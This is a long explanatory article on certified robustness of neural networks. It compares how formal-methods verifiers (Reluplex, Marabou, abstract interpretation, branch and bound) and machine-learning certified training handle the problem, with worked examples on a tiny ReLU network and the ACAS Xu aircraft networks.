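# Formal Methods and Machine Learning Approaches to Certified Robustness

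## What is a certified robustness guarantee, and which two communities produce it?

A certified robustness guarantee is a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, will alter a neural network's prediction. For a photograph labeled "car", the guarantee might be that the label stays the same even if every pixel changes, as long as none changes by more than 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

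Such proofs come from researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of software, and from researchers in machine learning, who build and train the networks.

### Adversarial examples

Interest in small changes began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest pixel change that would make the network output that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used approximate optimisation. It succeeded on every image they tried, on networks ranging from small digit readers to AlexNet, a large classifier for photographs. People could hardly tell the altered images, which the paper named adversarial examples, from the originals.

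Random noise does far less damage than distortions chosen to cause errors. One of their digit classifiers had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, chosen distortions averaging 0.058 were enough to make it misread its entire training set, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Testing with random noise would therefore have made the network look safe. For this reason, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial perturbations as small "but intentionally worst-case".

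Researchers tried to defend networks against adversarial examples, most successfully by adding such examples to the training data. But many defences that withstood the known attacks failed against later ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that testing such a defence shows only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example. To end the cycle of new defences and new attacks, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, proposed computing a limit on a network's error that holds against every attack of a given kind, including attacks not yet invented.

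### What the guarantee covers

The property to prove is local robustness. Write f(x) for the class the network gives to input x, and ε (epsilon) for the perturbation radius, the largest change the guarantee covers. The network is locally robust at x if

for every x' within ε of x, f(x') = f(x).

The set of all such x' is the perturbation ball. Its shape depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The maximum norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single coordinate, so in two dimensions its ball is a square. The Euclidean norm (L2) is ordinary straight-line distance. The point (0.4, 0.4) is 0.4 away from the origin in the maximum norm and about 0.57 away in the Euclidean norm.

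The choice of norm matters a good deal for images. A maximum-norm ball of radius 8/255, the example in the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024), lets every pixel change by up to 8 levels at once. A Euclidean radius instead limits the combined change across all pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

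The ball stands in for the set of images that a person would label the same way, which nobody can write down. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) explicitly assume that every point in a user-chosen region around the image should have the same class, and their proof does not check this assumption. They also wanted to cover scratches and changes of camera angle, which a small ball of pixel changes captures poorly.

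Local robustness also does not make an answer right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network that is confidently wrong at x can still have a valid guarantee, and then it remains confidently wrong throughout the ball. The proof also concerns only one input, so each new input needs its own.

Most methods work with the margin. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The margin is the score of the class picked for the original input minus the highest score among the other classes, and the prediction stays the same as long as the margin is positive. A method can therefore certify all of the infinitely many inputs in the ball by showing that the smallest margin among them is positive.

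For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the distance an input can move before its class can change. If the class depends on the sign of w·x + b, the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. With w = (3, 4) and b = 5, the origin is at distance 1 from the boundary, so no smaller change can flip its class. Neural networks have no such convenient formula because they are not linear.

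### A network small enough to follow by hand

The non-linearity usually comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A typical network alternates layers of weighted sums with layers of ReLUs.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, whose margin is

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2).

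The network predicts class A when the margin m is above 0 and class B otherwise. At the test point (0, 0), both ReLUs output 0 and the margin is 1, so the prediction is A. At (0.3, 0.1), the first neuron receives 0.4 and outputs 0.4, while the second receives −0.4 and outputs 0. The margin drops to 0.6, so the prediction is still A. However many points we test this way, infinitely many remain untested.

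Is the network locally robust at (0, 0) in the maximum norm with radius 0.4, that is, on the square where each input runs from −0.4 to 0.4? Is it locally robust at the same point and in the same norm with radius 0.6? The two communities answer these queries in different ways.

### Verifiers, certificates, soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". When it returns "violated", it should also supply a counterexample, which is an input within ε of the original that changes the network's answer. Brau and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a radius around the input within which the class cannot change. A program that produces certificates takes the input without ε and returns this radius. A verifier can be used to estimate the radius by repeated halving. If it proves robustness at 0.1 and refutes it at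 0.3, the next test is at 0.2, and so on.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when a violating input exists, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. People want both properties because either one alone is trivial to achieve. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, while one that always returns "holds" certifies every robust network but also every non-robust one.

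Sources define a complete verifier slightly differently. On the University of Pennsylvania lecture slides, it is one that proves every property that holds, while Brau and colleagues define it as one that produces a counterexample whenever the network is not robust. The difference is small for a sound verifier that always finishes, because if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists, then finding none proves that the network is robust.

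Soundness has limits in both communities. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that complete verifiers are typically sound for exact real numbers but not for the rounded arithmetic computers perform. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee relies on random sampling, so it holds with a chosen high probability.

Brau and colleagues remark that "robustness", "certification" and "verification" are sometimes used inconsistently across communities. For example, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define robustness by how far the network's output values move, while Brau and colleagues define it by whether the class changes. An input close to the decision boundary could meet the first definition and still switch class. In *Certified Defenses*, a certificate is an upper bound on the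 error an attacker can cause, not a radius. Cohen and colleagues call complete methods "exact" and sound but incomplete methods "conservative".

### From a robot arm to ImageNet

Formal methods researchers were the first of the two communities to verify neural networks, but not the first to study their robustness. Their field goes back to the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur worked out how to prove programs correct on paper. Urban and Miné describe how the avionics industry now uses an analyser called Astrée to show that C programs of up to a few million lines contain no run-time errors. From this point of view, a trained network is another program, and an unusually simple one because it has no loops.

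*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) presented what Urban and Miné call the first formal verification method for neural networks. It appeared at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). Pulina and Tacchella's test network had three hidden neurons and predicted the position, along one axis, of the tip of an industrial robot arm from the angles of its six joints. They wanted to prove that the prediction always stayed within the safe range of 0.35 metres either side of zero. The tightest range they could prove was 0.575 metres, and at 0.55 the tool found an input that broke the bound. The property covers all permitted inputs and does not involve perturbations. The paper uses "consistent" for what later authors call "sound".

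Szegedy and colleagues supplied the missing property three years later. Brau and colleagues give equal credit to Battista Biggio's group, whose computer security research had independently shown that an attacker could evade classifiers by altering their inputs.

Two papers at CAV 2017 then approached the subject from the verification side. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Most of the properties they proved were about collision avoidance (if the intruder is far enough away, the network always advises "clear of conflict"), but they also proved local robustness for certain inputs. They also showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so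 all known algorithms can take a very long time in the worst case.

The other CAV paper, by Huang and colleagues, addressed the local robustness of image classifiers. They replaced the infinitely many inputs in the ball with a finite set of small pixel changes and searched it exhaustively, layer by layer. They tried this on networks as large as those used for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Urban and Miné write that the tool sometimes found adversarial examples within seconds, but that proving there were none took too much computation to be practical for large images.

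Machine-learning researchers, meanwhile, trained networks that were easier to verify. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017 preprint, conference version 2018) draws a simple convex shape around all the outputs that a perturbed input could produce. If the class is the same everywhere in that shape, the input cannot be adversarial. The shape is larger than the true set of outputs, so the method sometimes raises a false alarm, but it never misses a real adversarial example. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer jointly with its certificate. They could guarantee that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 would push the error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, above 35%, though that is a high error rate by the standards of ordinary digit recognition.

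A second paper from the same year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), obtained useful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to its method. Here machine-learning researchers did what verifiers do, which is to prove something about a network that someone else has already trained.

Certified defences reached ImageNet in 2019 with randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues credit Mathias Lecuyer's group with proposing it as a provable defence, and they themselves derived the tightest possible radius for Gaussian noise. They reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, meaning that the classifier got 49% of test images right and provably kept them right under any perturbation within that radius.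 Its ordinary accuracy was 67%. According to Cohen and colleagues, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time.

### Who publishes where

The verification papers tend to appear at CAV and at TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing systems. Papers on certified defences appear at the three big machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

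Bibliographies show that the two communities tend to publish in different venues. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) lists *Reluplex* and the paper by Huang and colleagues in the same volume of CAV proceedings. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists the two papers by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang under ICLR and NeurIPS.

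The two communities overlap. Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska, whose verifier appeared at CAV, published follow-up work in 2018 and 2019 at IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. In 2019, POPL, the leading conference on the principles of programming languages, published a method by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues for certifying networks. The same year, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer-security conference, published Lecuyer's version of smoothing. *SoK* (2020), short for "systematization of knowledge", covers verification and robust training as one subject, and its acknowledgments list Singh among the people who gave feedback.

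People disagree about how much the two communities talk to each other. Urban (2024) wrote in *Abstract Domains for Machine Learning Verification*, a keynote abstract for a program analysis workshop that October, that much of the formal-methods research on machine learning had progressed with "minimal dialogue and collaboration with the ML community", where it "often goes underappreciated". She proposed surveying ways to make formal methods more appealing to that community.

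This is one researcher's judgement, from a paragraph announcing a talk, and it isn't backed by any count of citations or joint papers. Urban knows the literature well, having reviewed it with Miné three years earlier. Cordeiro and colleagues hold a similar view, though they too write from the verification side. They depict training and verification as two parallel pipelines with few working connections, and describe a divide between programming-language and machine-learning research that is "still awaiting resolution".

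Some of the papers above fit her description badly. Huang and colleagues tested their tool against attack methods from the machine-learning literature, and thanked Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, two of the best-known researchers on adversarial examples, for discussions. Cohen and colleagues cite *Reluplex*, Singh's work and the verifier by Huang and colleagues when they survey certification methods. But citing someone is much less than collaborating with them, and it has little bearing on Urban's second complaint, since machine-learning researchers could read and borrow from verification papers and still reject similar work submitted to their own conferences.

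## How does a formal-methods verifier check a trained network?

A formal-methods verifier checks whether a trained network satisfies a precise property, without changing the network's weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition between verifiers, defines each problem, or instance, as a network, a property and a time limit. The property has a precondition, which sets the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which sets what the network must output for them. For local robustness, the precondition is the perturbation ball, and the postcondition is that the original class keeps the highest score.

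Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, meaning an allowed input that breaks the postcondition. If they prove that none exists, the property holds.

### Turning the network into constraints

Take the example network from the previous section, with margin m = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2). At the point (0, 0) and radius 0.4, a counterexample would have to satisfy all of these constraints at once:

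- −0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4 and −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = −x1 − x2
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
- m = 1 − a1 − a2
- m ≤ 0

Urban and Miné give the same pattern for networks of any depth: limits on the inputs, a weighted sum for each layer, a ReLU for each neuron, and the negation of the desired property. Everything except the ReLUs is linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, either finds a solution to a system of linear constraints or shows that it has none.

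A ReLU has two linear pieces. When z is positive, the ReLU is active and a = z. When z is negative, it is inactive and a = 0. Once we pick a piece for every ReLU, the problem becomes linear and simplex can solve it. The example network has four combinations, but a network with n ReLUs has 2^n. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 10^90 linear problems.

### Reluplex and Marabou: split only when necessary

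*Reluplex*, the 2017 verifier for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, avoids most of these cases by delaying the choice. Katz and colleagues built it as a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a mix of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution.

Simplex starts with values that violate some constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex handles ReLUs the same way. It gives each neuron separate variables for the ReLU's input and output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

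Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, between 0 and 1, and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex proceeds as follows:

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons, so the solver raises what leaves the first neuron to 0.5.
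3. That neuron's ReLU is now broken, because 0 enters and 0.5 leaves. The solver raises the entering number to 0.5.
4. The entering number must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, which is correct. Every constraint holds, and x = 0.5 answers the question.

The solver never had to split either ReLU into its active and inactive cases. It does this only after repairing the same ReLU five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

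Two further techniques reduce the search. Reluplex computes tighter limits on each variable as it runs, and a ReLU needs no split if these limits rule out a negative input. On the aircraft networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. The solver also identifies which split caused a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction after eight nested splits and the fifth caused it, the solver can immediately undo the last three.

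Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, each about whether one output of an aircraft network could reach a certain value. With a limit of four hours per problem, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, within 93 seconds each. However, the value was reachable in every problem, so the comparison did not test how well the tools prove that a value is unreachable.

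Reluplex was a proof of concept. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), its successor Marabou began as a from-scratch re-implementation with its own linear programming engine. Urban and Miné write that Marabou can also divide the input region into smaller ones and check them in parallel. It keeps limits on each neuron's value as formulas in the network's inputs, which are often tighter than plain numbers. On four processor cores, it verified each aircraft benchmark within an hour.

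### Writing a ReLU as a switch

Mixed-integer linear programming expresses the same choice as an optimisation problem. All constraints are linear, but some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding first needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the number z entering each ReLU. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU could be in either state, and the encoding adds a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. In a common version, four inequalities then tie the output a to z:

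- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·δ
- a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give a = z, and z cannot be negative because a cannot. When δ = 0, the first and third give a = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0.

In the example network at radius 0.4, z1 runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so l = −0.8 and u = 0.8. Suppose z1 = 0.3. Setting δ = 0 would require a to be both at most 0 and at least 0.3, which is impossible, so δ must be 1 and a must be 0.3.

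The optimiser can now minimise the margin. If the minimum is above 0, the network is robust. Otherwise, the input that reaches the minimum is a counterexample.

Optimisers usually begin by letting δ take fractional values, which gives an easier problem, a linear relaxation that machine-learning researchers also use. The wider the gap between the limits l and u, the more this easier problem can differ from the real one, and the more switches the optimiser has to try both ways.

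Katz and colleagues found that Gurobi was quick when it could avoid case splits and timed out when it could not. Later tools do better by computing tight limits first. The developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that they still use a mixed-integer encoding with tight limits for smaller networks.

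### Why exact answers can take so long

Lazy splitting and tight limits reduce the number of cases, but the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues is a reason to expect that no method will always keep that number small. NP-completeness means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

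Their argument turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". The network takes 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not r" as 1 − r. For this clause it computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

If at least one of a clause's three terms is true, their sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0, and y = 1. If all three are false, y = 0. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the total can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

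Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra part to exclude them. The formula Katz and colleagues give for this does not work. For a tiny number t, they require ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) to lie between 0 and t. At x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so the formula allows a value it should exclude. The conclusion still holds because other formulas work. For example, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be at most 0 excludes everything between 0 and 1.

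NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular query can be much easier. To test verifiers, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random 3-SAT problems with known answers and up to 100 variables into networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools solved all 100 in 2025. Random problems of this size are much easier than the worst case, so this result does not contradict the theorem.

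A query is usually hard because many ReLUs can be either active or inactive for the allowed inputs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen demonstrated this with Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to have more such ReLUs without changing its output for any input. Whether the property holds doesn't change, but it becomes harder to verify. On a 2025 benchmark built partly from such rewritten networks, the best verifier settled 78% of the instances within the time limit.

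### Abstract interpretation: computing with sets

Another approach is to compute a region that contains every output the network could produce, as Wong and Kolter did with their convex shape. Formal-methods researchers call this abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the late 1970s to analyse ordinary programs. Like that shape, the region may include outputs that no input produces, so the method is sound but incomplete and may return "unknown" for a correct network.

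Intervals are the simplest kind of region. In the example at radius 0.4, x1 and x2 both lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so z1 and z2 both lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Each ReLU then outputs something between 0 and 0.8. If both output 0.8, the margin is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. Intervals therefore guarantee only that m is at least −0.6, so the verifier returns "unknown".

The margin cannot fall that low, because x1 + x2 would have to equal both 0.8 and −0.8 for both ReLUs to output 0.8. Interval arithmetic handles each neuron separately, so it ignores the fact that z2 is always −z1. For radius ε, it gives m ≥ 1 − 4ε, which proves robustness only for radii below 0.25. The true minimum is 1 − 2ε, so the network is robust at every radius below 0.5.

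Zonotopes preserve such connections by writing every value as a formula in shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here x1 = 0.4·e1 and x2 = 0.4·e2, so z1 = 0.4·e1 + 0.4·e2 and z2 = −z1. A ReLU is not linear, so it needs an approximation with a new unknown to cover the error. For z between −0.8 and 0.8, ReLU(z) always lies within 0.2 of 0.5·z + 0.2. This gives

a1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.2 + 0.2·e3 and a2 = −0.5·z1 + 0.2 + 0.2·e4.

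When we add them, the z1 terms cancel and leave 0.4 + 0.2·e3 + 0.2·e4, which is at most 0.8. The margin is at least 0.2, so the zonotope proves robustness without any splitting. Zonotopes are usually less precise than this. The example is symmetrical and has a single hidden layer, while in deeper networks every ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative adds another error, and the errors build up.

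CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, both rely on zonotopes. The best kind of region depends on the trade-off between precision and computation. Urban and Miné note that polyhedra, which can describe any set of linear relationships, are more precise than intervals but require much more computation. Astrée, the analyser for aircraft software, combines over 40 kinds of abstraction.

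Like a zonotope, a star set describes values as a fixed point plus multiples of fixed directions, but linear constraints can restrict the multiples. When a ReLU could be in either state, the verifier splits the star in two. One part keeps the inputs for which z is at least 0 and passes z through unchanged. The other keeps the remaining inputs and sets the output to 0. Splitting keeps the result exact, but each split can double the number of stars.

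Because the stars keep track of the inputs that lead to each output, a verifier can also work backwards. Kaulen and colleagues describe NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University that can use star sets to construct the complete set of counterexamples. For the example network at radius 0.6, that set is two small triangles in opposite corners of the square, where x1 + x2 is at least 1 or at most −1. Together they cover 1/36 of the square, so a randomly chosen test point would miss them about 97% of the time.

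### Branch and bound

Intervals are fast but often inconclusive, while trying every combination of ReLU states is exact but slow. Branch and bound starts with the fast method and splits a query only when it has to:

1. Compute a lower limit on the margin over the whole region. If it is above 0, this region is proved.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in the region. If there is one, stop and return "violated".
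3. If neither step settles the matter, split the region into smaller cases and repeat for each.
4. When every case is proved, return "holds".

At radius 0.4, intervals gave a lower limit of −0.6 on m, which is too low to prove the example network robust, so the verifier splits the problem on the sign of x1 + x2. When the sum is 0 or more, the first ReLU outputs the sum, which is at most 0.8, and the second outputs 0, so m is at least 0.2. When the sum is 0 or less, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 0.8, so m is again at least 0.2. The two cases cover every input in the square, so the network is robust at radius 0.4.

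At radius 0.6 the same split gives a limit of −0.2 in both cases, so it proves neither. This time the corner (0.6, 0.6) is a counterexample. The first ReLU outputs 1.2 there and the second outputs 0, so the margin is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the class changes from A to B. The verifier returns "violated", and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

The verifier could also have split the input ranges. At radius 0.4, halving only the range of x1 still leaves a limit of −0.2. Halving both ranges makes four smaller squares, and intervals prove a margin of at least 0.2 on each, but this takes four cases instead of two. Splitting inputs is often a good choice for networks with few inputs because it narrows every interval in the network. Image classifiers can have thousands of inputs, and halving one pixel's range barely changes the limits. PyRAT's developers say it splits inputs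 on smaller networks and problems, and ReLUs on larger networks.

Splitting on ReLUs must eventually finish, because once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and the verifier can compute the exact minimum. This makes the method complete, although the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Real tools combine most of these techniques. In 2025 NNV began each query by testing a fixed number of sample inputs. If it found no counterexample, it tried a rough star-set approximation, then a more precise one, and finally the exact method where possible. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines abstraction with Reluplex-style conflict analysis. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best-performing tools seem to be converging on branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

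### The aircraft networks, then and now

Katz and colleagues' study of the ACAS Xu networks is the best-known test of these methods. An earlier version of the collision-avoidance system used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, too large to fit comfortably on certified avionics hardware. The developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

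Regulators had previously relied on tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties and checked each on one or more networks. Property 3, for example, requires that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks they tested, in under eight hours altogether. It proved Property 1 for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on four more. The 41 proofs used 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 10^90 combinations possible in a single network.

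The Reluplex paper also tested local robustness at five points on one of the networks. Robustness took much longer to prove at larger radii. At one point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. At another, it found counterexamples at radii of 0.05 and above within four minutes.

These networks are now among the easier benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues describe 186 instances for the 2025 competition, with the first four properties checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

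The table compares Reluplex's results for the last six properties with those of nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University that uses star sets. Kaulen and colleagues list the 2025 instances by number, so the comparison assumes that the instances follow the order of the properties. The verdicts agree on every property for which Reluplex reached one.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | nnenum, 2025 |
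|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds, 5.4 hours | holds, 1.9 seconds |
| 6 | holds, 50 hours | holds, 4.7 seconds |
| 7 | timed out | violated, 33 seconds |
| 8 | violated, 11 hours | violated, 1.2 seconds |
| 9 | holds, 28 hours | holds, 2.9 seconds |
| 10 | holds, 5.5 hours | holds, 1.5 seconds |

Not all of this improvement comes from better algorithms, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and Reluplex was a prototype. But hardware alone probably doesn't explain a drop from 50 hours to 5 seconds.

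### What the answers are for

The ACAS Xu study shows that this community wants a verifier to give a definite answer on whether a specific component meets each requirement on a list. Robustness is only one possible requirement. The competition's benchmarks also include networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, whose estimates must respond in specified ways to changes in the sensor readings, and networks that predict how to run a power grid, whose predictions must stay within physical limits. In the competition, a proof and a counterexample earn the same number of points.

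Some properties still take too much computation to verify exactly. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a form of robustness that covers all inputs at once, but managed it only for small networks. The proof requires two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small ball. Until recently, the competition's standard format for properties could not express a property of two copies of a network. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version released in 2026 can.

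A counterexample can lead to a change in either the network or the property. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn, they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away.

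## How do machine-learning researchers build networks that can be certified?

Machine-learning researchers usually start with a proof method that takes little compute and change the network until the proof succeeds. The verifiers in the previous section instead keep the network's weights fixed and search for a proof, even if this takes hours.

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, makes networks hard to attack but doesn't make them easy to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, the network classified 73% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image proved robustness for only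 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

Researchers build certifiable networks in several ways. Certified training keeps an ordinary network but trains it on the bounds that a verifier would compute. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with a majority vote of its answers on noisy copies of the input. Lipschitz-bounded networks have layers that cannot amplify a change in the input by more than a known factor.

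### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class, so a larger margin gives a smaller loss. The example network from the earlier sections has a margin of 1 at the origin, so its loss there is 0.31 if A is the correct class.

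To make a network robust, researchers try to reduce its worst-case loss, which is the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball. Computing this loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so they use an approximation that either underestimates or overestimates it.

An attack may underestimate the worst-case loss. In the maximum norm with radius 0.4, the worst points for the example network are the corners (0.4, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.4), where the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. An attack that stopped at (0.3, 0.3) would give a loss of only 0.51. Adversarial training reduces the loss at the point the attack finds, which may not be the worst one.

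Bound propagation gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss, which may be higher than the true value. For example, if interval bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.6, the loss is at most 1.04. Certified training reduces this upper limit. With two classes, an upper limit below log 2, about 0.69, means the margin is positive throughout the ball, so training and the proof use the same calculation.

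Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the best-known version. It applies the interval arithmetic from the previous section during training, and gradient descent uses the final bound to adjust every weight. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the intervals widen at every layer, which makes early training unstable. Researchers therefore choose starting weights that keep this growth steady.

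IBP training changes the network so that intervals work well on it. In the example network, intervals fail at radius 0.4 because they allow both hidden neurons to output 0.8 at once. If we remove the second neuron, the margin becomes 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2), and intervals prove its exact minimum of 0.2. The network is then easier to certify, but it also classifies (−0.6, −0.6) as A instead of B, which makes it less accurate if B was correct.

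Wong and Kolter's method loses less precision. Suppose the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Their relaxation confines the output a between two parallel lines:

λz ≤ a ≤ λz − λl, where λ = u/(u − l).

In the example, l = −0.8 and u = 0.8, so λ = 0.5 and a lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.4. This is the same band as the zonotope's in the previous section, and it proves a margin of at least 0.2 for the original network with both neurons. The upper limit on the loss falls from 1.04 to 0.60, which here is the true worst case. A network trained on these bounds should have to give up less.

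### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Networks trained on tighter bounds usually end up with fewer certified inputs. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on the MNIST digits with several kinds of bounds. To measure tightness, they applied each kind to a network that had received only ordinary training and plotted the share of certified images against the radius. The area under that curve is the tightness score. The last column shows the share of images certified at a maximum-norm radius of 0.3 after training with each kind of bound.

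| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox: intervals only at undecided ReLUs | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R): intervals in all layers but the last | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN: as above, with an adjustable lower line | 3.36 | 70.2% |

For any fixed network, hBox certifies every input that intervals certify. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one kind of bound is always tighter than another, the best possible network for the tighter bound has at least as many certified inputs as the best one for the looser bound. Training with the looser bound can still give better results because gradient descent doesn't find the best network for the tighter one.

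They trace the difficulty to two properties of the bounds, continuity and sensitivity. Some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN, for example, bounds a ReLU below by a ≥ 0 when u is at most −l, and by a ≥ z otherwise. If a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the lower bound on its output is 0. If a small change in the weights moves the upper end to 1.01, the lower bound drops to −1. The true output has barely changed, but the loss jumps, and the gradient on one side of the jump gives no information about the other side.

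Wong and Kolter's bounds are continuous but sensitive, meaning that the loss depends on the weights in a complicated, non-linear way. The slope λ depends on the weights of all the earlier layers, and the final bound multiplies such slopes together. Interval bounds are also continuous but much less sensitive, so gradient descent makes steady progress on them even though they are loose.

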